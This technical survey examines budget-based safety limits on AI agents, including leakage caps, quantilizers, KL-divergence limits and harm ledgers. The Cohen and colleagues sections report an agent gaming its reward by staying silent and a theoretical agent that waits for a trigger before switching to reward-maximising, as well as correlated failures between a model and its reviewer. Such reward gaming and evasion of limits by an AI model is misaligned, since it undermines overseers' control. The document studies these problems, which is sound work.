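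The number of minimal unsafe sets can be enormous. If a forbidden capability requires one member from each of 30 pairs, there are about a billion. But checking whether a given set is minimal appears to be fast. Spera's algorithm quickly finds everything that a set unlocks, so a gate can run it once on the whole set and once with each member left out. Spera's claim that this check is coNP-complete, which would make a fast method very unlikely, therefore appears to be mistaken.

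The gate can use the same algorithm to check the agents' combined capabilities before each action, so it does not need the full list of minimal sets either. The main obstacle in this model is getting a complete set of rules, rather than computing time. Someone has to realise that outside access and payroll records are dangerous together before the gate can count that combination against the budget.

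If the agent can run programs, the gate must also determine what they do. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent that runs a harmless program and then, only if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm means predicting whether the harmless program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. Waiting until the agent requests the dangerous program does not solve the problem, because anyone can rewrite a program in infinitely many ways without changing its behaviour, and no algorithm can recognise every version without making mistakes. With fixed limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but is still PSPACE-complete, so large cases are probably infeasible to compute.

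These results rule out a gate that refuses every dangerous program and no harmless ones. A gate can still refuse whatever it cannot show to be safe, for example by allowing only a short list of tools with strict limits on their inputs. The agent then loses every useful action that the gate cannot analyse.

Cautious charges also use up the budget faster. With a budget of 100 units and a maximum harm of 1, a gate that charges 0.001 per action can approve about 55,800 actions. If it has to charge 0.01 to be safe, it can approve about 5,600. If only the maximum harm is known, it has to charge 1 and can approve only 100.

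## Budgets for information an AI system gives away

Of the harms a budget might cover, unwanted disclosure is the closest to privacy loss, because in both cases the budget limits how much an observer can learn from a series of outputs. A language model provider may want to cap what a user learns about a dangerous subject, and a hospital what an agent's answers reveal about its patients. A filter that checks each response separately cannot enforce such a cap, because several acceptable answers can together reveal as much as a forbidden one.

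### A cap on forbidden answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, state the idea formally for language models. They start with a question that the provider does not want to answer and a set of forbidden answers to it. A user initially gives each answer a some probability p(a), and after reading a series of responses h gives it the probability p(a | h). The leakage is

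Σ p(a | h) · ln( p(a | h) / p(a) ),

where the sum covers only the forbidden answers. Its average over the responses the model might give is the expected impermissible information leakage.

Suppose a user knows that a dangerous chemical is in one of four warehouses and thinks each equally likely. The provider wants to keep the location secret, so all four answers are forbidden. A response that names the right warehouse leaks ln 4 (about 1.39), and one that correctly rules out two warehouses leaks ln 2 (about 0.69).

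A (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism alters or withholds the model's responses so that the expected leakage over k responses is at most ε. The limit must hold for any k questions and for every initial belief in a collection that the provider specifies. Nobody can check every possible set of k questions, so Glukhov and colleagues derive a bound from single responses. If each response on its own leaks at most ε, their theorem says that

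expected leakage over k responses ≤ kε + D.

The extra term D measures how strongly each response depends on the earlier ones, given the correct answer. It is zero if, given that answer, the model's responses are deterministic or independent of one another. In the XOR example, where neither published bit reveals anything alone, D is ln 2, the amount the two bits reveal together.

The theorem is non-adaptive, meaning that all k questions are fixed in advance. The mechanism also handles each response without access to the earlier ones, because a user can open a new conversation for every question. But a real user chooses later questions after reading earlier responses, and by then her beliefs have changed. The limit of ε covers only the initial beliefs in the provider's collection, and her new beliefs may lie outside that collection.

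The theorem also needs a correction. The last step of its proof sums over all answers, including permitted ones, so it does not establish the bound for forbidden answers alone. Suppose the forbidden answer has a probability of 10% and produces two responses that are independent coin flips. One permitted answer, with a probability of 45%, always produces two heads, and another, also at 45%, always produces two tails. After a single response, the probability of the forbidden answer is still 10%, so that response leaks nothing and D is zero. But if one response is heads and the other is tails, the forbidden answer must be correct. The expected leakage from both responses is about 0.08, although the formula gives a bound of zero.

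A stricter condition solves both problems. The provider's collection must contain every belief a user could reach during the conversation, and each response must depend only on the question, the correct answer and fresh randomness. The next response then leaks at most ε on average after any history, so k responses leak at most kε even when the user adapts her questions. In the coin example, this condition raises ε to about 0.08, because a user who has seen one head can learn that much from the second response.

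### Withholding answers at random

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a simple mechanism modelled on randomised response. It returns the model's response with probability t and an empty response otherwise. If an empty response reveals nothing, the expected leakage falls to t times its original value. The provider therefore sets t to ε divided by the largest leakage any single response could cause, capped at 1.

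The model's usefulness falls in the same proportion. In the warehouse example, suppose the provider allows a total leakage of 0.1 over 100 responses, or 0.001 each. A single response can leak up to 1.39, so t is about 0.07%, and the mechanism lets through roughly one response in 1,400. Wherever the provider applies the mechanism, ordinary users also lose the other 1,399.

Even then, a user who asks for the location 100 times has about a 7% chance of getting it. The budget allows this because it limits the average leakage, and most users learn nothing. For a fact that could enable a catastrophe, a provider might care much more about that 7% than about the average.

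A cleverer mechanism can't remove the conflict entirely. Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any such mechanism, an ordinary user can learn from a response, apart from ε, only information that the forbidden answer would not settle or that points towards permitted answers. A security engineer who needs to understand the same software flaw as an attacker therefore learns almost nothing from the response.

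### Three measures of leakage

Glukhov and colleagues' measure is a variant of mutual information, which takes the same average over all answers, forbidden or not. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) argue in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* that mutual information can rank systems in the wrong order. In one of their examples, applied here to a random 64-bit password, one system publishes the whole password if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise publishes only the number 1. Another system always publishes the first nine bits. The first system gives away the whole password one time in eight, while an attacker who knows the nine bits from the second has only a one in 2^55 chance of guessing the rest. Yet mutual information ranks the first system as safer, at about 8.2 bits compared with 9 for the second.

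Issa and colleagues propose maximal leakage instead. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can raise an observer's chance of correctly guessing the secret, or anything that depends on it. For a secret x and an output y, it equals

ln Σ max Pr[y | x],

where the sum covers all outputs and the maximum covers all possible secrets. For the password, it is about 61 bits in the first system and 9 in the second.

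| Measure | Randomised response with fair coins | Adaptive questions | Side information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.13, if "yes" and "no" are equally likely | A bound can fail once the user's beliefs change | A bound can fail for someone who knows more |
| Maximal leakage | ln 1.5, or 0.41 | Bounds add if they hold after every history | Knowing more about the secret does not raise it |
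| Differential privacy | ln 3, or 1.1 | Bounds add if they hold after every history | The bound holds whatever else the observer knows about the data |

Maximal leakage works better than mutual information because the only part of the observer's beliefs that affects it is which secrets she considers possible. With two responses, the largest joint probability of any pair of outputs, across all secrets, is at most the largest probability of the first output times the largest probability of the second given the first. Summing over all pairs gives at most the product of the two separate limits. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of this sum, so the bounds for the two responses add.

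All three measures assume that the observer does not know the random choices that hide the secret, such as the random bit in the XOR example.

Maximal leakage averages over outputs, so it can be small even if a system occasionally reveals a secret in full. If a system publishes a yes-or-no secret with probability one in a million and otherwise publishes nothing, its maximal leakage is only about one in a million. Such a system can satisfy differential privacy only with a nonzero δ.

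Maximal leakage also gives a limit that doesn't depend on adding noise, since it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Ten yes-or-no answers can raise the chance of guessing a password from one in a million to at most about one in a thousand, however cleverly the user chooses the questions. Ordinary text has too many possible outputs for this limit to help. A response of 500 tokens, the word fragments a model writes in, could carry about 8,300 bits if the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens.

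### Agents that retrieve private records

Much recent work on privacy budgets concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents retrieved for it. One private version splits the retrieved documents into groups, has the model use each group to propose the next token, and releases a noisy majority vote. A single document can change only one group's vote, so moderate noise can hide that document's influence.

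*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) surveys five such systems and finds that their ε values are not comparable. Three of them guarantee an ε for each answer. At ε = 10 per answer, basic composition gives a total of 1,000 after 100 answers, and the optimal composition bound lowers that total by less than 0.001. The papers on these three systems give no bound for a whole series of answers.

*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a separate privacy budget for each document, much as Feldman and Zrnic do for each person. The system uses a document's budget only when the document's relevance to the question exceeds a threshold. The threshold must not depend on the other documents. If the system took the 50 most relevant documents, each document's selection would depend on the scores of all the others, and every question would have to use some of every document's budget.

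In the main experiments, each document could contribute to only one answer. This kept the total ε at 10 for 100 questions, whereas composing separate guarantees needed a total ε above 1,000 to give similarly useful answers. Wu and colleagues tested small models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. In two of their question sets, most documents were relevant to only one or two questions.

Related questions use up the same documents much faster than unrelated ones. Zhang calculates that, if each document can contribute only once, a document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of being used up after about 70 questions. A document relevant to 25% of questions reaches that point in fewer than three. If a user repeats a question, the answers after the first may be poor. Wu and colleagues suggest giving the model its earlier answers as extra documents. Reusing them causes no further privacy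 loss, because it only post-processes answers that were already released.

Another approach spends the budget once, to create a synthetic collection that resembles the private documents. The system can then answer any number of questions from this collection without using more of the budget, as long as it never consults the originals again. But its answers can't draw on any detail missing from the synthetic collection. With one such method, Wu and colleagues often got worse answers at ε = 200 than from a model with no documents.

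Even a valid bound for the whole series may give little protection. At ε = 10, an output can be about 22,000 times as likely with a document as without it. Wu and colleagues' systems were tested with an attack that tried to detect whether particular documents were in a medical collection. It did no better than chance, but Zhang points out that the guarantee would permit almost perfect detection, so the result is evidence only about that attack on that collection. The guarantee also covers only one document, and a patient may have many. For a patient with 20 documents, the general bound rises from 10 to 200.

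Showing users the source documents breaks the guarantee. A system can't show a document that isn't in its collection, so differential privacy allows it to show any given document with a probability of at most δ, whatever the value of ε.

### Accounting over a whole session

Agents add routes to private data, and several proposals budget for one of them. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) fixes in advance how many private calls an agent may make while it writes prompts from a user's history. Every call counts, including failures and retries, and the analysis pads the record to its full length so that the number of calls reveals nothing. In one example, the agent writes four prompts with up to eight calls each. At ε = 0.025 per call, the calls total 0.8, and choosing the best prompt adds 0.3. Reading the agent's stored memory has a separate budget.

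*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) divides a fixed privacy budget among the root values in an agent's work and gives more to those with more influence. The error from Laplace noise is inversely proportional to ε, the budget a value receives, so total error is smallest when each value's share is proportional to the square root of its influence. For example, a value with four times the influence of another gets twice the budget.

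Other budgets protect the user from a remote model. In *AVEC* (2025), a program on the user's device assigns an ε to each query it sends and caps the sum. The formula gives more sensitive queries a larger ε, which normally means less noise, so it may protect them less. *PlanTwin* (2026) limits how many details about each object a local gatekeeper reveals to a planning model in the cloud. On 60 tasks, four planners used between 58% and 62% of the budget on average. The budget assigns points to each disclosed field, such as 0.5 for an object's type, so the total does not bound what the planner can infer.

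According to *Agents That Know Too Much*, accounting over a whole session remains unsolved mainly because an agent's actions are protected in different ways. In one session, an agent might get a noisy count from a database, read a file it has permission to open, save a note to memory and send a message to another agent. The count has an ε, but permission to read the file does not limit what the agent reveals from it. If the agent repeats a sentence from the file word for word, no finite ε describes that disclosure, so it cannot be included in a total for the session.

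Memory makes a session hard to define, because a note from one conversation can reappear in another, possibly with a different user. The survey found no mechanism that deletes or revokes private data already written to an agent's memory. It recommends information-flow control, which labels data and blocks forbidden transfers between tools, memory and other agents. These labels can track a secret through several steps, but they don't measure how much an answer reveals.

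### Records and facts

Noise can protect one person's record because a useful statistic barely depends on that record. For example, a survey of 10,000 people that uses randomised response with fair coins has a standard error of only about one percentage point.

A fact about the world is different, because the useful answer is the fact itself. To protect a yes-or-no fact with differential privacy, a provider would have to make the model's responses almost equally likely whether the fact was true or false. With a total ε of 0.1, someone who starts with even odds could then guess correctly at most 52.5% of the time. The model would have to give wrong answers almost half the time or give no useful answer, and ordinary users would get the same poor answers.

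Differential privacy is designed to let researchers publish general conclusions, such as a study's finding that smoking causes cancer, even if the finding reveals a smoker's risk. A budget for dangerous knowledge is meant to block this kind of general conclusion.

Some facts lie between the two cases. A limit of ε = 0.1 on a document also protects a trade secret that appears only in that document. If the secret appears in 20 documents, the general bound for all of them is ε = 2, which allows an observer's odds to rise by a factor of about 7. With 200 documents, the bound is ε = 20 and the factor is almost 500 million.

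## Budgets for departure from a trusted policy

A gate that budgets for harm has to estimate how much harm each action might do. It can avoid that estimate by instead limiting how far an agent departs from a reference policy, a way of acting that people already trust to be safe, such as the choices of a careful human assistant. A budget for departure keeps more of the mathematics of differential privacy than a budget for harm does.

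### The transfer inequality

Let ρ(B) be the probability of an event B when the reference policy acts, and π(B) its probability when the agent acts in the same environment. The agent is within (ε, δ) of the reference if, for every event B,

π(B) ≤ e^ε · ρ(B) + δ.

This is the definition of differential privacy with two policies in place of two neighbouring data sets, except that for safety the bound has to hold in only one direction. Suppose the reference policy would leak a customer's file in one task in 10,000. An agent within (1, 10⁻⁶) of it would leak a file in at most about 2.7 tasks in 10,000. If the reference policy never does something, the agent does it with a probability of at most one in a million.

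Under the transfer inequality, nobody has to list the bad events, because an agent close to the reference policy almost never does what the reference almost never does. In the shared drive example, someone had to specify for the gate that outside access and payroll records are dangerous together. With the inequality, it is enough that the reference almost never combines the two.

The inequality also covers later harm, assuming that people and other systems respond in the same way to the same actions. For example, it applies to damage from a password left in a log file, because that damage would be just as likely if the reference policy had left the password there.

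The charges are also easier to calculate. The probability of a whole history is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the results. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. If both policies are language models, each assigns a probability to every token, so a gate can compute the ratio instead of estimating it.

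### Reusing a holdout set

An inequality of this form already protects statistical analysis against false discoveries. Machine-learning researchers usually train a model on one set of data and test it on another, called the holdout set. The test is reliable if the model does not depend on the holdout set. But researchers test many models on the same holdout set and use each result to choose the next model, so the later models may fit chance patterns in that set.

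*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) compares this analyst with one who tests her final choice on fresh data. It defines max-information as the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the analyst's output can raise the probability of any particular data set. If max-information is k bits, a bad event, such as a seriously misleading test, is at most 2^k times as likely as on fresh data. An approximate version adds a small allowance β, which has the same role as δ.

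If the analyst chooses her final test after seeing ten yes-or-no answers computed from the holdout set, her risk of a misleading result is at most 1,024 times what it would be on fresh data. Ten yes-or-no answers about a password likewise raise the chance of guessing it by at most a factor of 1,024.

Max-information adds up under adaptive composition, and post-processing cannot increase it. Differential privacy also limits it. For an analysis of 10,000 records at ε = 0.01, the general limit is 144 bits, which is too large to be useful. But if the records are independent draws from one population, Dwork and colleagues prove a limit of about 4.6 bits with β at one in a million. The probability of a bad event is then at most about 24 times its probability on fresh data, plus one in a million.

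Thresholdout, a reusable holdout algorithm, makes a budget last much longer. The analyst submits a quantity such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm compares the quantity's average on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If the difference is below a noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed herself. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with Laplace noise and reduces the budget by one. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

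The analyst therefore uses up the budget mainly by overfitting, although noise sometimes causes a charge for a sound model. Under the simpler of the paper's two bounds, with a 5% chance of failure, going from a thousand queries to a million requires only about 60% more data, while doubling the number of charges requires twice as much data.

An agent's budget for departure can work similarly. When the agent draws its action from the reference policy itself, the likelihood ratio is 1, so routine work uses none of the budget.

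### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a kind of agent around a limit on this ratio. She was concerned with agents that maximise a score that omits something their designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and accidentally causes a crash.

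A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected score and keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability. It then samples from those actions in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth of what the reference policy might do.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the main property that no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. The quantilizer therefore satisfies the transfer inequality with ε = ln(1/q) and δ = 0. If every action has an unknown, nonnegative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's. At q = 0.1, both limits are a factor of 10.

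The agent reaches the full factor of 10 if every harmful action is in the best-scoring tenth. Even so, no strategy with the same cap on the ratio has a higher expected score, because the quantilizer already gives the best-scoring actions all the probability that the cap allows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A maximiser with a flawed score might search the whole heap and pick the rotten one.

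The guarantee needs a reference whose safety doesn't depend on good outcomes offsetting bad ones. Suppose half the reference's actions do 100 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured harm. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. Carey proves that quantilizers have no performance guarantee when the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions.

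Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores: driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop and playing pinball. The quantilizers imitated only the human demonstrations with the best scores. In all three tasks, they did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximise the flawed score. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

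### Six steps at a tenth

The guarantee weakens quickly over repeated choices. With q = 0.1 at each of six steps, the likelihood ratio can reach 10⁶, so an event with a probability of one in a billion under the reference may have a probability of one in a thousand. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Advanced composition does not help with quantilizers. Except possibly at the cut-off, every action a quantilizer might take is exactly 1/q times as likely as under the reference, so the logarithm of the ratio is at its maximum every time. Differential privacy also bounds the ratio from below, which keeps the mean loss small, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 never takes the worst 90% of actions, so its ratio has no such bound. The probability that all six actions come from the best tenth is one in a million under the reference and 1 under the quantilizer.

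An agent that met a two-sided bound of ε = 0.01 at each step would fare much better. After 1,000 steps, with δ at one in a billion, advanced composition gives a total ε of about 2.1. An event with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference policy would then have a probability of at most about 9.5 in a billion under the agent's policy. But at each step, no action could be more than about 1% more or less likely than under the reference policy, so the agent could hardly improve on that policy.

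A quantilizer faces a similar limit if it spreads its budget evenly. To keep the total factor at 10 over 100 steps, it would have to sample from the best 97.7% of actions at each step.

The agent can do more by ranking whole plans. If it samples from the best tenth of the reference policy's complete plans, no plan becomes more than 10 times as likely as under the reference, regardless of length. The agent can approximate this by drawing n complete plans from the reference and following the one with the highest score. By the union bound, any bad plan is then at most n times as likely as under the reference. Ranking whole plans requires the agent to score each plan reliably before carrying it out, which includes predicting how the environment will respond.

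The agent can also save its budget for the choices that matter most. A filter can add up ln(1/q) for each quantilized step and let the agent follow the reference policy everywhere else. When the budget runs out, the agent can keep working by following the reference policy, which uses none of the budget.

### Limits on average divergence

Developers of language models more often limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy. This is the mean of ln(π/ρ), the counterpart of privacy loss, over the agent's own behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe this limit as standard in reinforcement learning for language models, where training rewards good outputs and subtracts a penalty for divergence.

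Korbak, Perez and Buckley derive the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). This policy is the reference distribution with each output's probability multiplied by e^(r/w) and then rescaled, where r is the output's reward and w is the weight of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than e^(1/w) times as likely as it was under the reference distribution, which is about 22,000 times at w = 0.1. This bound gives a valid transfer inequality, but only for the exact optimum, which real training can miss.

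A cap on KL divergence alone gives much weaker protection against rare events, because a large ratio on a few outputs barely affects the average. If an event has probability p under the reference and x under the agent, the divergence is at least

x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

The table gives the largest x that each budget allows when p is one in a billion. Budgets are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

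| Budget | Cap on every likelihood ratio | Cap on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 2.7 in a billion | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 22 in a million | 52% |
| 20 nats | 49% | 97% |

Under a KL cap, keeping the probability of this event below one in a million would require a budget of about 0.000006 nats. Dwork and colleagues give the same warning about mutual information, which is a KL divergence. One bit of mutual information can allow a one-in-a-million event to happen about 2.5% of the time, while one bit of max-information limits its probability to two in a million.

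A KL cap still has an advantage over a cap on total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event. Any agent with a finite KL divergence from the reference policy gives zero probability to events that are impossible under the reference. A total variation cap doesn't guarantee this, and Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent maximising reward under such a cap raises the probability of reward-maximising actions only. If those actions are dangerous, even a perfect reference policy doesn't help.

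### References that are learned predictors

Nobody can write down a careful assistant's policy as a list of probabilities, so developers instead use a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution makes KL limits unreliable for advanced agents.

Training penalizes a predictor heavily for giving a low probability to things people do, but much less for giving some probability to things they never do. Suppose trusted assistants never delete backups, but the predictor gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the assistants.

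A good predictor must assign some probability to behaviour it has not seen. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of about one in a million that the next action is a deletion, after a million actions without one. If a quantilizer can multiply that probability by 10⁶ over six steps, the transfer inequality gives no protection. A cap on the likelihood ratio therefore has the same weakness as a KL cap when the reference overestimates the chance of harmful behaviour.

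The main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that treats every computer program as a possible description of people's behaviour. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For every such program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event first happens, and then maximises reward. Until the event happens, no data can distinguish the two, so if the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program keeps about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

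An agent can wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then switch to maximising reward. The total KL divergence depends on the length of the extra instructions this requires, however long the agent continues afterwards. More training data increases the divergence very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, as Cohen and colleagues prove.

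Their experiment shows part of this effect in a real model. An agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, plays a teacher in a conversation and earns reward when the student's replies sound positive. The software caps the agent's total KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back.

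The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and continuing it then used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent was only moderately successful. A language model judge rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in about 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in about 85%.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent in this way. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the agent's divergence from real teachers was probably more than 10 nats, even when its divergence from the predictor was less. The results also show why the total matters. Over 256 tokens, 20 nats averages less than 0.1 nats per token, which looks like a tight limit. Yet when Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the total, silence was just as common with 10 nats and more common with 20.

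The evidence is limited. The harm was only an unhelpful teacher, the model was weak by later standards, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little. They acknowledge that the experiment did not test the theorem's assumption that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.

One proposal is to use a pessimistic predictor as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible. If people never delete backups under one of those hypotheses, deletion gets a probability of zero. As long as the true description of the trusted people is among the hypotheses, the predictor never overestimates the probability of an action. An agent that stays within a given budget relative to the predictor therefore also stays within that budget relative to the people.

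The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator on which the proposal is based asks a person for help. An earlier theorem shows that these requests become rare over time. But nobody knew how to compute such a predictor efficiently when the paper appeared, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

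### Copyright and many prompts

Vyas, Kakade and Barak use a similar comparison for copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). For each copyrighted work, the reference is a model trained without access to it. A model is near access-free on a prompt if, for every work, its outputs stay within k bits of that reference. When k limits the largest likelihood ratio, the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the reference model to produce a copy of the work.

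Their method trains two models on separate parts of the data. If each work appears in only one part, at least one of the models has never seen it. In one version, the combined model gives each output the lower of the two probabilities, then scales the results up to sum to 1. If the lower probabilities sum to one half, scaling doubles them and k is 1 bit. The pessimistic predictor also takes the lowest probability, for much the same reason, so that one source with no basis for an output is enough to suppress it.

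The limit applies to one prompt at a time. Aloni Cohen notes in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that near access-freeness protects against a single prompt chosen independently of the training data, but guarantees nothing over many prompts. Under basic composition, a limit of 1 bit per prompt allows a factor of about a million over 20 prompts. A provider could cap the total for each user, but the definition doesn't require this.

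*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that a model can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying. One prompt can be enough if the user builds it from a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. The budget limits the model's probability of producing an output to a small multiple of a reference model's, so the choice of reference matters as well as the size of the budget. A detailed enough prompt could make even a model that never saw the work likely to reproduce parts of it, and a small multiple of a high probability gives no protection. Aloni Cohen proposes an alternative called clean-room protection, which considers the user's behavior as well as the model's.

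### Safe references and useful agents

For an AI agent, the trusted policy has to be safe over the whole sequence of actions. Suppose a human assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with each action. Over 10,000 actions, the chance is about 1%, and an agent whose total budget lets it make any outcome up to 10 times as likely could raise that to about 10%. People also earn trust on tasks of ordinary length, with breaks and supervision, so their record may be weak evidence of how safe the same habits would be over a much longer run.

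*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and testing alone is not enough to establish that trust. To show with 95% confidence that a reference distribution's risk of disaster is below one in a billion per run, testers would need about three billion complete runs without a disaster. Designers no longer have to predict what the agent will do, but they still need strong evidence about the reference distribution.

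The inequality limits good events as strictly as bad ones. If the reference would solve a certain research problem one time in a million, an agent limited to a factor of 10 can solve it at most one time in 100,000. To reach even odds, the agent needs a factor of 500,000, or an ε of about 13. The same budget would allow a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference to happen as often as one time in 2,000.

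Harmless changes also use up the budget. Cohen and colleagues' agent used part of its 20 nats to switch from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so more reward. A new layout and a new kind of harm count equally against the budget if they are equally unusual under the reference policy.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting how strongly an agent optimises would not be worthwhile, because it restricts all of the agent's planning and actions and significantly reduces performance. This objection is strongest where developers want the agent to do things no trusted person could do. It matters less for routine work, where the trusted policy is already competent and the agent only needs to choose that policy's better options consistently.

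Jessica Taylor suggests limiting the agent's impact only in a chosen domain, so that it can optimise freely elsewhere. A company might keep an agent close to human practice when it handles payments but let it write software without that limit. This reduces the loss in performance, but the designers must decide in advance where harm could occur, and the transfer inequality protects them from mistakes only within the domain they choose.

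## Budgets for expected harm and for the chance of catastrophe

A gate can also limit harm directly, without a trusted policy for comparison. It must then quantify the risk of every action, either as an expected amount of harm or as a probability of catastrophe. A simple ledger gives an exact guarantee for both, provided the charge for each action is high enough.

### A ledger of expected harm

The cautious gate described earlier charges each action an upper bound on its expected harm given the full history, and approves the action only if the total charged stays within a cap. Suppose the cap is $100 of expected harm, and an agent proposes a $500 payment with at most a 2% chance of going to the wrong account. The charge is $10, so the cap allows ten such payments.

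Zhang and colleagues prove in *CASEL* that the expected total harm of the approved actions then never exceeds the cap. Let hₜ be the harm that action t would do and rₜ its charge, and let Dₜ be 1 if the gate approves the action and 0 if it doesn't. The gate settles Dₜ and rₜ before the action runs, so for any given history, Dₜhₜ averages at most Dₜrₜ. Averaging over all histories and adding up the actions gives

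E[D₁h₁ + D₂h₂ + …] ≤ E[D₁r₁ + D₂r₂ + …] ≤ cap.

The last step holds because the ledger stays within the cap in every session. The proof does not assume independence or a maximum harm per action, and it holds even if the agent chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones.

This guarantee limits only the average harm. An expected loss of $100 allows up to a 1% chance of losing $10,000, the most that Markov's inequality permits. A tighter limit on the chance of a bad session requires a cap on the harm of each action, as in the bound from Freedman's inequality.

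The proof also requires a true upper bound after every history, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a calibrated estimate is not one. A gate's estimates are calibrated if, for example, 2% of the actions it rates at 2% go wrong. Half of those actions might carry no risk and the other half a 4% risk. An agent that mostly proposes the riskier kind does up to twice the harm the ledger records.

They tested such a ledger in a simulation with tasks of 20 actions each, charging each action its estimated probability of failure times its estimated consequence. The true expected harm exceeded the charge for 54% of the actions that the gate ran without further checks. Overcharges for other unchecked actions offset much of this, so the harm from unchecked actions exceeded the budget by only 10% at one setting and 2% at a setting twice as large. A bigger gap was that the ledger charged nothing for actions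 that the gate had verified, tried in a sandbox or sent to a person, although these still caused about half of all the harm.

The ledger also led to more serious errors for the same amount of computing. They occurred in 11.8% of tasks with the ledger and 7.0% without it. When the ledger was full, it triggered extra checks, which the gate used on whatever came next, often a low-risk action late in the task. Ending the session instead would avoid that waste but lose the rest of the agent's work. The simulation relied on assumptions about how well each kind of check works, so the comparison might change with real checks.

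### The chance of catastrophe

For an irreversible catastrophe, the gate can charge each action an upper bound on the probability that it causes the catastrophe, given the history so far and that no catastrophe has yet occurred. The same ledger works if the first catastrophe counts as a harm of 1 and everything else as 0. The expected total harm is then the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, so capping the total charges also caps that probability.

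These charges behave like δ in differential privacy, which adds up in full even under advanced composition. They don't get the square-root reduction that ε does, because a probability of catastrophe is already a mean and has no fluctuations to cancel.

Assuming that the actions are independent hardly lowers the bound on the chance of catastrophe. If each of 10,000 actions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the charges add up to 1%, and the exact chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.995% if the actions are independent. A 1% cap over 10,000 actions therefore allows an average charge of about one in a million. Under the same cap, the average charge must be ten times smaller for ten times as many actions.

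Testing to that standard takes millions of trials. If the true risk were one in a million, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about three million trials. At one action per second, those trials would take five weeks of continuous testing. If exactly one trial fails, the developers need about 4.7 million in total to reach the same conclusion.

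Testing complete sessions takes about as many actions as testing actions individually. If 299 sessions of 10,000 actions each finish without a catastrophe, the developers can be 95% confident that the risk per session is below 1%. Only the sessions need to be independent of one another, so the actions within a session can affect each other in any way. However, these tests don't give the gate a charge for each action.

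If an agent makes a dangerous error in one action in 1,000, and a second model reviewing its work misses one such error in 1,000, developers can reach one uncaught error per million actions, but only if the two models fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this assumption by having two copies of one model handle each of 6,000 tasks in turn. In 90% of the tasks where either copy failed, both did.

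If two models that each fail once in 1,000 had the same overlap, they would fail together about 0.95 times in 1,000, nearly a thousand times the rate expected if their failures were independent. The overlap was significantly smaller when the second model was different from the first, but choosing one from another company made no significant further difference. The models in the experiment failed far more often than once in 1,000, so the overlap for rare errors could be different.

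### Dividing the allowance

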